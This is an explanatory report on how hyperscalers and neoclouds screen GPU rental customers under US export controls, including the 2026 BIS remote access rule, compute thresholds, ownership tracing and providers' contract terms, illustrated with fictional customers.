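# How neoclouds and hyperscalers screen their customers

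## Neoclouds, hyperscalers and what it means to screen a customer

Companies that train or run large AI models need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. They can buy GPUs and house them in their own buildings, or rent them over a network from a cloud company. Some of the largest developers rent. OpenAI, for example, has committed to buy all the computing capacity of a campus in Abilene, Texas, from the cloud company Oracle, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025).

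A customer with remote access uses chips over a network without possessing them, but can train the same model as someone who owns the same chips. This complicates US export controls, which have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out that the controls at the time did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through a cloud. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Three years later, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to keep customers from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. This remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

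Heim and Egan argued that renting also has an advantage for governments. A chip exporter has little control over its chips after the sale. A cloud company can check who its users are, measure how much computing each uses, and cut any of them off. This advantage depends on the cloud company doing the checking. Customer screening is everything a provider does to decide whether to start or keep serving a customer.

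In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) expected strict checks to fall on a small number of well-resourced US providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia. Many much younger companies have since entered the market. By November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) was tracking 209 providers of rented GPUs. The newcomers may not screen their customers as the older clouds do. Where their screening differs, the kind of company may not be the cause, because the providers also differ in size, home country and type of contract.

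### The providers and their products

Hyperscalers are the very large general-purpose clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and many other services. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). AWS took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or roughly $100 billion together.

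A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as the leaders, and puts the group's revenue at $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and just over $25 billion for the whole year. Quarterly revenue had more than tripled in a year. CoreWeave alone held about 2% of the cloud market by the third quarter of 2026. Contracts have grown even faster. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. The neoclouds must borrow and build before they can earn this money.

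Regional providers are smaller GPU clouds that serve one country or region, often from a single data center or for a single large tenant. Nobody seems to publish a separate count of them. ABI Research counted 558 data centers operated by neoclouds in 2025, including both CoreWeave's sites and those of small specialists that cater to local compliance needs. The 209 providers in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* likewise include hyperscalers, marketplaces and national projects.

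All of these companies sell some mix of the same few products. An on-demand instance is a virtual machine (a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) that the customer rents by the hour and can start or stop at will. A reserved cluster is a set of servers on a fast shared network, rented for a fixed term. Nanos and colleagues list terms from one month to three years, while Ontiveros and colleagues say neocloud contracts typically last two to three years, with an upper end of five. With bare metal, the customer rents whole physical servers and runs its own software on them, so the provider sees little of the work. With a managed service, the provider sees more of it because it also runs some of the software, such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to the GPUs.

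The product probably affects screening as much as the type of company does. Someone who opens an account on a website and starts one GPU may never deal with a salesperson. A customer that wants a thousand GPUs for three years has to negotiate a contract, and the provider has weeks to ask questions and a strong financial reason to check whether the customer can pay. A neocloud that sells only large reserved clusters could therefore know its customers better than a hyperscaler knows the users of its cheapest instances, even if its policy is no stricter.

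### Companies that fit the definitions badly

Oracle sells databases and business software, runs a general cloud, and held 4% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026. Its product list resembles a small hyperscaler's, but Ontiveros and colleagues call it an "Investment Grade Neocloud" because it leases its data centers, borrows to fund its growth and depends increasingly on very large GPU contracts. They believe its largest GPU customer in mid-2025 was ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Counting Oracle in either group would make that group look much more open to Chinese customers, so it is safer to treat Oracle separately.

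Former cryptocurrency miners are hard to classify for a different reason. Several miners moved into AI because they already had the large power grid connections that AI data centers lack. Crusoe was still nominally a miner in mid-2024, when it signed a 15-year deal to supply Oracle with the Abilene data center. Whether Crusoe is a neocloud depends on what it rents out and to whom, not on its history as a miner. In Abilene, Crusoe is a landlord to Oracle, which sells computing to OpenAI. Core Scientific, another former miner, has a similar 570-megawatt deal with CoreWeave, although Synergy Research Group ranks Core Scientific among the leading neoclouds. The distinction matters for screening because a landlord screens one tenant, perhaps once in fifteen years, while the company that operates the GPUs has to screen everyone who logs in.

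Some companies resell capacity they do not own, including online marketplaces where users can rent a single machine from an owner they don't know. A reseller whose main business is GPU rental is a neocloud by the definition above, even if it owns no GPUs. But resale splits the work of screening. The owner of the chips knows the reseller and the reseller knows the user, but the owner may not know the user. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into anyone to whom a customer sublets. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which advises companies that sell or ship chips, treats it as a warning sign if a cloud company cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

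### Five questions about one customer

The usual name for checks of this kind is know-your-customer, or KYC: establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The term comes from banking. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts, governments developed KYC against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and researchers later proposed it for large-scale cloud computing. US banks must identify their customers and the people behind them, look harder at risky ones, watch accounts over time and report what looks suspicious. Carried over to GPUs, and with the government's lists added, the work comes down to five questions:

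1. Who is the customer?
2. Is it on a government list?
3. Who owns it?
4. What will it do with the chips?
5. Does its later behavior fit its answers?

Marlow Speech, a fictional startup, asks a neocloud for 64 GPUs (eight servers with eight GPUs each) for six months. It says it will train a speech-recognition model for call centers.

To establish who Marlow is, the provider asks for its registered name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, and checks them against a public company register. Egan and Heim suggest asking for these items, among others. Marlow is a Delaware company formed in March 2025, with a one-page website. BIS advises companies to check whether a new customer was formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and to be wary of one with little online presence. Both flags apply to Marlow, but they would also apply to many honest AI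 startups, so a flag is only a reason to ask more questions.

The provider next compares the names of Marlow and its directors with the government's lists and finds no match. The main ones are the Entity List, which is BIS's list of parties that generally need a license to receive US technology, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. The provider should also check the address, since BIS warns of customers that share a location with a listed party. List checks are cheap and easy to automate, but a company set up last month to hide a listed buyer will pass them.

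Ownership takes more work, partly because it covers both beneficial owners and the ultimate parent. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim adopt, a beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it, so five passive investors with 20% each would not count. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Marlow's two founders hold 40% between them. A Singapore holding company has the other 60%, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. That makes Marlow a restricted-country customer, meaning a customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

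This does not by itself make the rental unlawful. The remote access rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide restricted-country customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a common rental GPU, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Marlow's 64 would total about 1 million, a twelfth of the threshold. But the threshold applies to the combined total at a data center, or across several linked ones, so a dozen tenants like Marlow would together exceed it. A provider that doesn't check who owns its small customers can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

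What Marlow will do with the chips is the hardest thing to confirm. Egan and Heim concede that a provider may have trouble verifying a customer's stated purpose. Many clouds promise not to look at customers' data, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. The provider can at least judge whether the size of the order fits the stated purpose. Sixty-four GPUs for six months is about 280,000 GPU-hours. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for training, the total is about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is plausible for a specialized model, and about 250 times less than the 10²⁶ operations that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set as its reporting threshold for large models. Egan and Heim aimed their proposed in-depth checks at the largest training runs, so those checks would not have applied to Marlow.

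The last question stays open for as long as Marlow is a customer. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), providers already keep billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, and data on the health of their machines, but by design they usually cannot inspect the content of the work. A provider could still notice if Marlow asked for 500 more GPUs in its third month, if its logins started to come mainly from a country where it claimed to have no staff, or if a second startup with the same director ordered another 64 GPUs. The second startup's order would resemble "structuring" in banking, where some customers split their transactions into smaller ones when US banks had to report those above $10,000 a day. A provider can catch this only by linking its own accounts, and it cannot see what Marlow rents from a competitor.

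### Law, terms and practice

Whether anyone asks Marlow these questions depends on the law, the provider's terms and what its staff do from day to day, three things that outsiders easily confuse.

Much of US export control forbids an outcome and leaves companies to find out enough to avoid it. A company may not proceed with a transaction when it knows that a violation will follow, and BIS adds that it may not "self-blind" to escape a license requirement. The same BIS document recommends, but does not require, checks such as asking for a business license or a signed statement of end use. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the proposal is not binding.

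Terms are the contract between provider and customer. They can be stricter than the law: a provider is free to turn away every company with a Chinese parent, including those it could lawfully serve. Such a clause gives the provider grounds to close Marlow's account, but it does not show that anyone has checked who owns the Singapore holding company. If the sales team never asks about ownership, Marlow gets its GPUs in breach of the provider's terms, though quite possibly without any breach of the law.

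Screening practice is the hardest of these to observe from outside, and the history of banking gives a reason not to infer it from the rules. Egan and Heim recount that US banks had a legal duty to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce it for more than a decade and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

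## Which rules apply when the provider, the chips and the customer are in different countries

US export controls apply mainly to goods. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. Cloud rental fits this scheme poorly because the provider's headquarters, the chips and the customer can be in three different countries, and only data crosses a border when the customer logs in. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS treated renting out computing power as outside its rules.

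### Why renting was not an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who runs a program on a remote machine receives the results of a calculation but no hardware. BIS reasoned similarly that letting a foreigner use software hosted on a US server was not an export, so long as the user could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

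The position mattered much more once the chip controls began in October 2022. Because of it, a provider in Japan could rent thousands of H100s to a company in Shenzhen without a license, a gap that Heim and Egan pointed out to BIS.

Two older restrictions covered services. Treasury sanctions stop a US provider from renting to a sanctioned company, and BIS rules restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction or certain foreign military-intelligence agencies, whatever form the support takes. Neither stopped a provider from serving an ordinary Chinese technology company.

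### Earlier attempts to cover cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers run a customer identification program much like a bank's. A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity and find out who its beneficial owners were. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had the same duties. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

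The proposal based these duties on the provider's nationality, so it would have covered a US company's chips both in Texas and abroad, and would have treated AWS and Lambda alike. Comments closed in April 2024, and the department has not issued a final rule. The part about AI training also lost some of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it.

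In May 2025, BIS then issued guidance on how its existing rules could apply to cloud providers. A company might need a license to ship advanced chips to a provider, and a provider might need one to put its chips to a new use. In either case, the company had to know that the chips would train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This left out most commercial customers. But the restrictions that the guidance interprets have no minimum number of chips, so it is still relevant to rentals too small for the new rule. For example, a provider that knows it is helping to train a model for Chinese military intelligence may need a license even for eight chips.

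Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to let BIS control remote access as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentions a bill still pending in the Senate in mid-November, which is probably this one.

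### How the remote access rule works

BIS issued the remote access rule under the 2018 act, without the new powers in the bill, which may explain why the rule works indirectly. It restricts shipments and transfers of chips according to who will use them remotely. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule. The 2009 opinion therefore still applies in part, though it now protects far fewer providers.

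The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new license requirement in section 744.24 of the regulations. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will give restricted-country customers a significant volume of computing power. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

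The headquarters test applies to the customer, so the data center's location makes little difference. BIS's text covers the affected data centers "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as being in arms-embargoed countries.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. If a server maker ships 5,000 GPUs to an operator that has publicly announced a large Chinese tenant for them, the server maker would have trouble denying knowledge. It would have a much better defense if the operator had instead given credible answers about its customers and later turned out to have lied. So a chip seller now has a legal reason to ask about its customer's customers.

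The license requirement can also arise long after the chips arrive. Suppose a provider in Japan bought 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese companies, but its main tenant leaves in 2027 and it rents the chips to a Chinese-owned company instead. The provider may need a license even though no hardware moves, because the regulations treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if whoever has the chips now took no part in the original sale. The firm also notes that BIS has removed the *de minimis* allowance, under which a foreign-made product with a small share of US content can escape US controls. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by buying servers that a foreign manufacturer built with US chips.

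Providers that already served restricted-country customers above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For a company that has to keep buying new chips, losing access to them could be worse than a fine. Qualifying shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a short grace period, which ends on December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

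BIS made the rule effective immediately and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS could still change the details, but providers have to comply in the meantime.

#### Due diligence and the recommender exception

According to the rule's opening summary, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters should perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This has to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries. The license test is narrower and depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. For example, a French startup with a 15% Chinese investor is not a restricted-country customer, but its provider should still find out about the investor.

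The Bureau of Industry and Security is more specific about customer checks in its January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China. As a condition of the license, the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there.

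The remote access rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS justifies the exception by saying that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to large Chinese internet companies. But the GPUs that train a recommender can also train a language model, and a provider that rents out bare metal mostly has to rely on the customer to say which one it is training. Many neoclouds will have this problem more often than hyperscalers, because bare metal is a bigger part of what they sell.

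### The threshold in chips

A "significant" volume means more than 12 million TPP. The number of chips this represents depends on each chip's TPP, which is its rated speed multiplied by bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The rated speed must exclude "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations and lets Nvidia advertise figures up to twice as high.

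| Nvidia chip | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200, in an eight-chip server | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers |
| B300, in a 72-chip rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

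The last two are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the threshold is fixed, each new generation lowers the number of chips a provider can rent out without a license. Marlow Speech's 64 H100s used up a twelfth of the allowance, while the same number of B300s would use up almost a third.

The amount of computing power below the threshold is small by the standards of leading AI developers but still useful. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The 757 H100s would supply that many hours in about five months.

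TPP measures speed, so the threshold seems to depend on how many chips a provider rents out, not on how long. On that reading, a provider would exceed it by renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a week, but not by renting out 700 for three years.

Chips in "linked" data centers count together toward the threshold, and Morrison Foerster describes these data centers as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could in principle rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers and stay below the threshold in every one. But it would struggle to train one large model across them, and if the provider connected them well enough to help, they might count as linked. The law firm suggests that operators of several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, and names the aggregation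 method as a subject for comments to BIS.

Linking probably creates more work for hyperscalers than for most neoclouds. A hyperscaler typically groups nearby data centers into a region with a shared network, and many small Chinese-owned customers could together exceed the limit there. A regional provider with one building and 500 H100s cannot exceed it. The difference comes from size and network design, so a neocloud that grows into a network of connected sites will face the same problem.

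### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says companies already need a license to export advanced chips "for" entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. If "for" includes a customer that only rents the chips, some providers that built data centers abroad for Chinese tenants may have needed licenses before November 2026.

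Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* gives one reason to contest them, stating that export controls before the rule did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Providers can also point to the May 2025 guidance, in which BIS advised companies about weapons and military intelligence in particular. That focus is odd if every shipment for a Chinese cloud customer already needed a license.

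BIS could reply that its claim can be read as concerning the earlier shipment of the chips, while the 2009 and 2014 opinions concern the rental. A server maker that sent GPUs to Malaysia solely to fill a Chinese company's order might have exported them "for" that company even if the later rental was not an export. This argument looks strongest for a data center built around one Chinese anchor tenant and weak for a general cloud that bought chips first and found customers afterward.

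### Finding the ultimate parent

Most of these rules depend on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and that parent may be several levels of ownership above the company that signs the contract. For example, Orchard Vector, a fictional company in Singapore, might want to rent 2,000 H100s for a year.

The provider first gets Orchard Vector's entry from Singapore's company register, which shows that a British Virgin Islands company owns all its shares. Ownership records there are much harder for outsiders to obtain, so the provider asks Orchard Vector for a certified ownership chart and supporting documents. These trace the ownership to a Cayman Islands company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to that company's annual report, its head office is in Hangzhou. Orchard Vector is therefore a restricted-country customer, although none of the companies in the chain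 is incorporated in mainland China. A head office in Hong Kong would have had the same result, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

This chain is easy to follow because each company owns all of the next and the top one publishes accounts. If a Chinese company owned 45% of Orchard Vector and twenty funds owned the rest, it would be less clear whether Orchard Vector had a parent. Some Chinese groups also control companies through contracts instead of shares, which would not appear in a share register. A careful provider would ask who appoints the directors, who guarantees the rent and who will have administrator accounts, because the answers may show who is in control when the ownership percentages don't.

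In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50% or more. It then suspended this rule from November 10, 2025. The suspension is set to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends it (BIS, 2025). When the rule applies, a provider has to add up the stakes of all listed parties, wherever they are, rather than only identify the customer's ultimate parent. For example, two listed companies with 25% each could bring a customer under the rule without either being its parent.

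A neocloud with thirty large customers could trace each one's ownership by hand. A hyperscaler would find it very expensive to do this for every small account, and would probably have to start with its biggest users.

### Five countries with a separate license requirement

The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no restricted-country customer is involved. BIS's reason is that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up elsewhere. As Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out, BIS has not given the evidence country by country.

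Chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have a US ultimate parent are excluded from this requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion removes only the license requirement based on destination, so a US provider in Malaysia with Chinese-owned customers still has to comply with section 744.24.

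One could argue that the exclusion favors hyperscalers, since all three are American. But so are several of the largest neoclouds.

| Provider | Headquarters | Where it operates | US exclusion in the five countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Seattle | Worldwide, including all five | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Redmond, Washington | Worldwide, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore | Yes |
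| Google Cloud | Mountain View, California | Worldwide, including Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore | Yes |
| CoreWeave | New Jersey | Mainly the US, with sites in Europe | Yes |
| Lambda | California | Mainly the US | Yes |
| Crusoe | San Francisco | Mainly the US, with capacity in Iceland | Yes |
| Nebius | Amsterdam | Finland, France, Iceland, the UK, Israel and the US | No |
| Nscale | London | The UK, Norway and the US, among others | No |

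The exclusion depends on the provider's nationality, so CoreWeave qualifies just as AWS does. Hyperscalers will probably benefit more at first because they already have data centers in these countries, while the American neoclouds have built mostly at home and in Europe. Foreign providers are at a disadvantage. If Nebius wanted to open a site in Malaysia, its supplier would need a license before sending the first chip, even if every customer were Malaysian. The same applies to regional providers such as YTL in Malaysia and Indosat in Indonesia, which could avoid the five countries only by giving up their home markets.

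#### How Nebius became a Dutch company without a Russian business

Nebius is unusual because its own ownership might once have raised the questions it now has to ask customers. Its parent was Yandex N.V., a holding company registered in the Netherlands that owned Russia's largest search engine and was listed on Nasdaq in New York. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

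In July 2024, the holding company finished selling its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion. It kept an AI cloud business, a data center in Finland and several smaller technology companies. It then changed its name to Nebius Group, and its shares resumed trading in October 2024.

Russia is under a US arms embargo, so if Nebius had stayed under a parent headquartered in Moscow, its suppliers would have needed licenses to send it any advanced chips. The sale removed this obstacle, but it did not make Nebius American, so Nebius still cannot use the exclusion in the five countries. Nebius was legally registered in the Netherlands both before and after the sale, which is another reason for a provider to check where a company's management and business are, not only where it is registered.

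### One customer in three places

Orchard Vector's 2,000 H100s total about 31.7 million TPP, well over the threshold. Whether anyone needs a license to rent the chips to Orchard Vector depends on where they are.

Suppose first that a US provider offers chips in Texas. On the most natural reading of section 744.24, it needs no license. The section applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a US company that buys chips and keeps them in the United States does none of these. A customer's remote login does not by itself change that. BIS's phrase "wherever located" could be read to include Texas, but the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its stated aim concerns computing power in foreign ones. The provider would still have to check Orchard Vector against sanctions lists and avoid supporting weapons or military-intelligence work.

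This is a strange result, because Orchard Vector could train the same model in Texas as abroad. It has some logic, since chips in Texas are harder to divert and US authorities can more easily demand records from the provider or order it to stop. But the January 2024 proposal, which would have required US providers to identify foreign customers they serve from the US, is not in force. The gap helps Lambda, most of CoreWeave's business, and any other provider whose chips are mainly in the US. A hyperscaler can also use it by steering a customer to one of its US regions.

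If the same provider offers chips in Malaysia, the exclusion for US companies lets its supplier send them there without a destination license, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. But Orchard Vector's parent is in Hangzhou, and the order exceeds the threshold. If the supplier knows the chips are for Orchard Vector, it needs a license under section 744.24 before it ships them. If the chips are already in Malaysia and have served other customers, the provider needs a license for the change of use. An order for 700 H100s would need neither license, unless other restricted-country customers at that data center or linked ones brought the total above 12 million.

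Now suppose a Dutch provider offers chips in Finland. Neither the company nor the data center is American, and the chips may have come directly from Taiwan. US law still applies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept this rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips. Finland is not among the five countries, so serving Finnish customers requires no destination license, but serving Orchard Vector requires the same license under section 744.24 as in Malaysia.

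So for this customer, an American provider abroad and a European provider in Europe have much the same duties. The provider's nationality would matter if the Dutch company moved its data center to Malaysia, where it would also need a license for the destination. None of these cases depends on whether either company is a neocloud.

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

To enforce the threshold, BIS needs to know which customers use a data center, who owns those customers and how many chips they have. Customs officers can inspect GPU shipments, and BIS can check that the chips are still where the exporter said they would be, but these inspections don't show who logs in. BIS will mostly have to get this information from the providers, their suppliers or informants.

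Bureaucracy Times questions whether BIS can enforce the rules and notes that it is unclear how the government will measure success. The paper also asks how much of the diversion problem new license requirements can solve, compared with better enforcement of the old ones. As recently as 2025, BIS reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which includes four of the five newly restricted countries. AIAIAI.FYI reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the older, simpler controls on physical shipments. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

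The difficulty may be greater because the officials who must now interpret terms such as "linked data centers" apparently did not draft them. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

BIS has ways to make companies comply without inspecting many data centers. It can put a provider on the Entity List, which would cut off its supply of new chips, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. Sellers also have their own reasons to be careful, and Morales reports that Nvidia has warned customers about the legal risk of serving Chinese clients. In an early sign that the rule is having an effect, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of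 delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December, about two weeks after the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may return once providers have licenses, and some customers may move to data centers that don't check who owns their customers.

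## What providers' terms and sign-up procedures require

A provider that needs to know who owns its customers could ask them at sign-up, but the standard terms of AWS and CoreWeave don't include this question. Marlow Speech, the fictional startup with a parent in Shenzhen, could accept either company's terms without lying or disclosing its parent.

### What customers promise

To open an AWS account, a customer needs a valid email address and form of payment. The AWS customer agreement (2026) also requires every customer to promise that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a list of restricted parties, such as the Entity List. Marlow can honestly promise this because its Shenzhen parent isn't on any list. The requirement would exclude a subsidiary of a listed company, but not an ordinary customer from a restricted country.

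Customers promise less under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022). They confirm that they are not on a US list of prohibited parties and are not located in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Crimea, but they promise nothing about their owners. CoreWeave still had these terms online in August 2026, although the list of countries was out of date. The US had ended its broad sanctions on Syria in mid-2025, and it had embargoed two more occupied regions of Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, four months before CoreWeave last modified the terms.

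Crusoe (2026) requires new customers to supply whatever information it needs for its "compliance obligations", which could mean a full ownership chart or just a name and address. Customers must also report within 30 days if someone acquires more than half of their voting rights or equity. Crusoe should therefore learn if a Chinese company buys an existing customer, but this clause would not reveal a parent company that already owned the customer at sign-up.

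| | AWS | CoreWeave | Crusoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | June 1, 2026 | June 30, 2022 (still online August 27, 2026) | July 29, 2026 |
| Needed to sign up | Email address, form of payment | Account with valid billing details | User ID, password, unspecified compliance information |
| Countries excluded by name | None | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Crimea | None |
| Promise about lists | Not on any government's list, including the Entity List | Not on any US list; names only Treasury lists | No separate promise, but must obey export and sanctions law |
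| Promise about owners | No listed party owns or controls the customer | None | Must report a change of control |
| Resale | Banned | Banned unless CoreWeave authorizes it | Banned |
| Provider's access to customer data | To run the service or obey the law | Also to investigate suspected breaches | Also to investigate banned uses |
| Suspension | At once for security risks, possible fraud, legal liability or a material breach | At once for a material breach by a reserved customer | At once if the law requires it; after 24 hours for breaches of the use policy |

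All three companies also require customers to obey the law, including export controls. But the remote access rule places the duty to get a license on whoever ships or transfers the chips. Marlow does neither, so this requirement doesn't oblige it to get a license under the rule. Crusoe's terms are broader and forbid customers to use the service in a way that "causes the breach of" export laws, which could apply to a customer whose ownership takes Crusoe over the threshold. All three sets of terms are older than the rule, and the companies may revise them.

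The table alone is not enough to conclude that hyperscalers are stricter than neoclouds, because two of CoreWeave's own documents differ about as much from each other as CoreWeave's terms do from AWS's. Companies that apply to ARENA, CoreWeave's program for testing its servers before buying, promise that they, their directors, officers and employees, and any company that controls them are not on a restricted list, and here CoreWeave does name the Entity List. CoreWeave can reject any application, ask for documents to prove compliance with trade laws, and require regular check-ins about how the customer is using the service. These trade terms are stricter than those for customers who pay under the 2022 terms, probably just because they are newer. Their promise about lists is in some ways wider than AWS's, since it covers a customer's staff.

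### Resale and banned uses

A ban on resale helps with screening because it means the provider's customer is also the user of the chips. AWS and Crusoe ban resale in their standard terms, while CoreWeave allows authorized resellers. Smaller clouds' terms vary. Under GMI Cloud's *Reseller Agreement*, clients can resell GPU time only to end customers that GMI Cloud approves. If GMI Cloud checks the names it receives, this could solve the problem of a chip owner knowing the reseller but not the user.

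Exoscale, a European cloud company, has a separate certificate for GPU customers, the *End User Certificate GPU*. Under it, customers may not share access or pass on resale rights without Exoscale's written consent, and any transfer must also comply with US export licensing rules. Exoscale can cut off a customer immediately if it has reason to believe that the customer or an affiliate is violating those rules. The certificate is more specific about GPUs than AWS's general agreement, although AWS is American and far larger. Exoscale depends on US chips, which may be why it applies US export law in a contract with European customers.

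GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* requires customers to stop their staff and contractors from using any software or data that they would need an export license for, unless GMI Cloud agrees in writing. To comply, a customer must know the nationality of its staff and which materials US law controls, which may be a lot to expect of a small startup.

Most of the banned uses are older problems of web hosting. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans phishing, malware, attacks on networks and unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, among other things, but has no rule on what kinds of AI model a customer may train. It also forbids customers to hide their identity or contact information, which bears on screening. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* (2025) starts with a ban on any unlawful purpose. Crusoe's main terms come closer to the concerns behind export controls by excluding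 "high risk activities", which Crusoe defines to include creating or operating weaponry.

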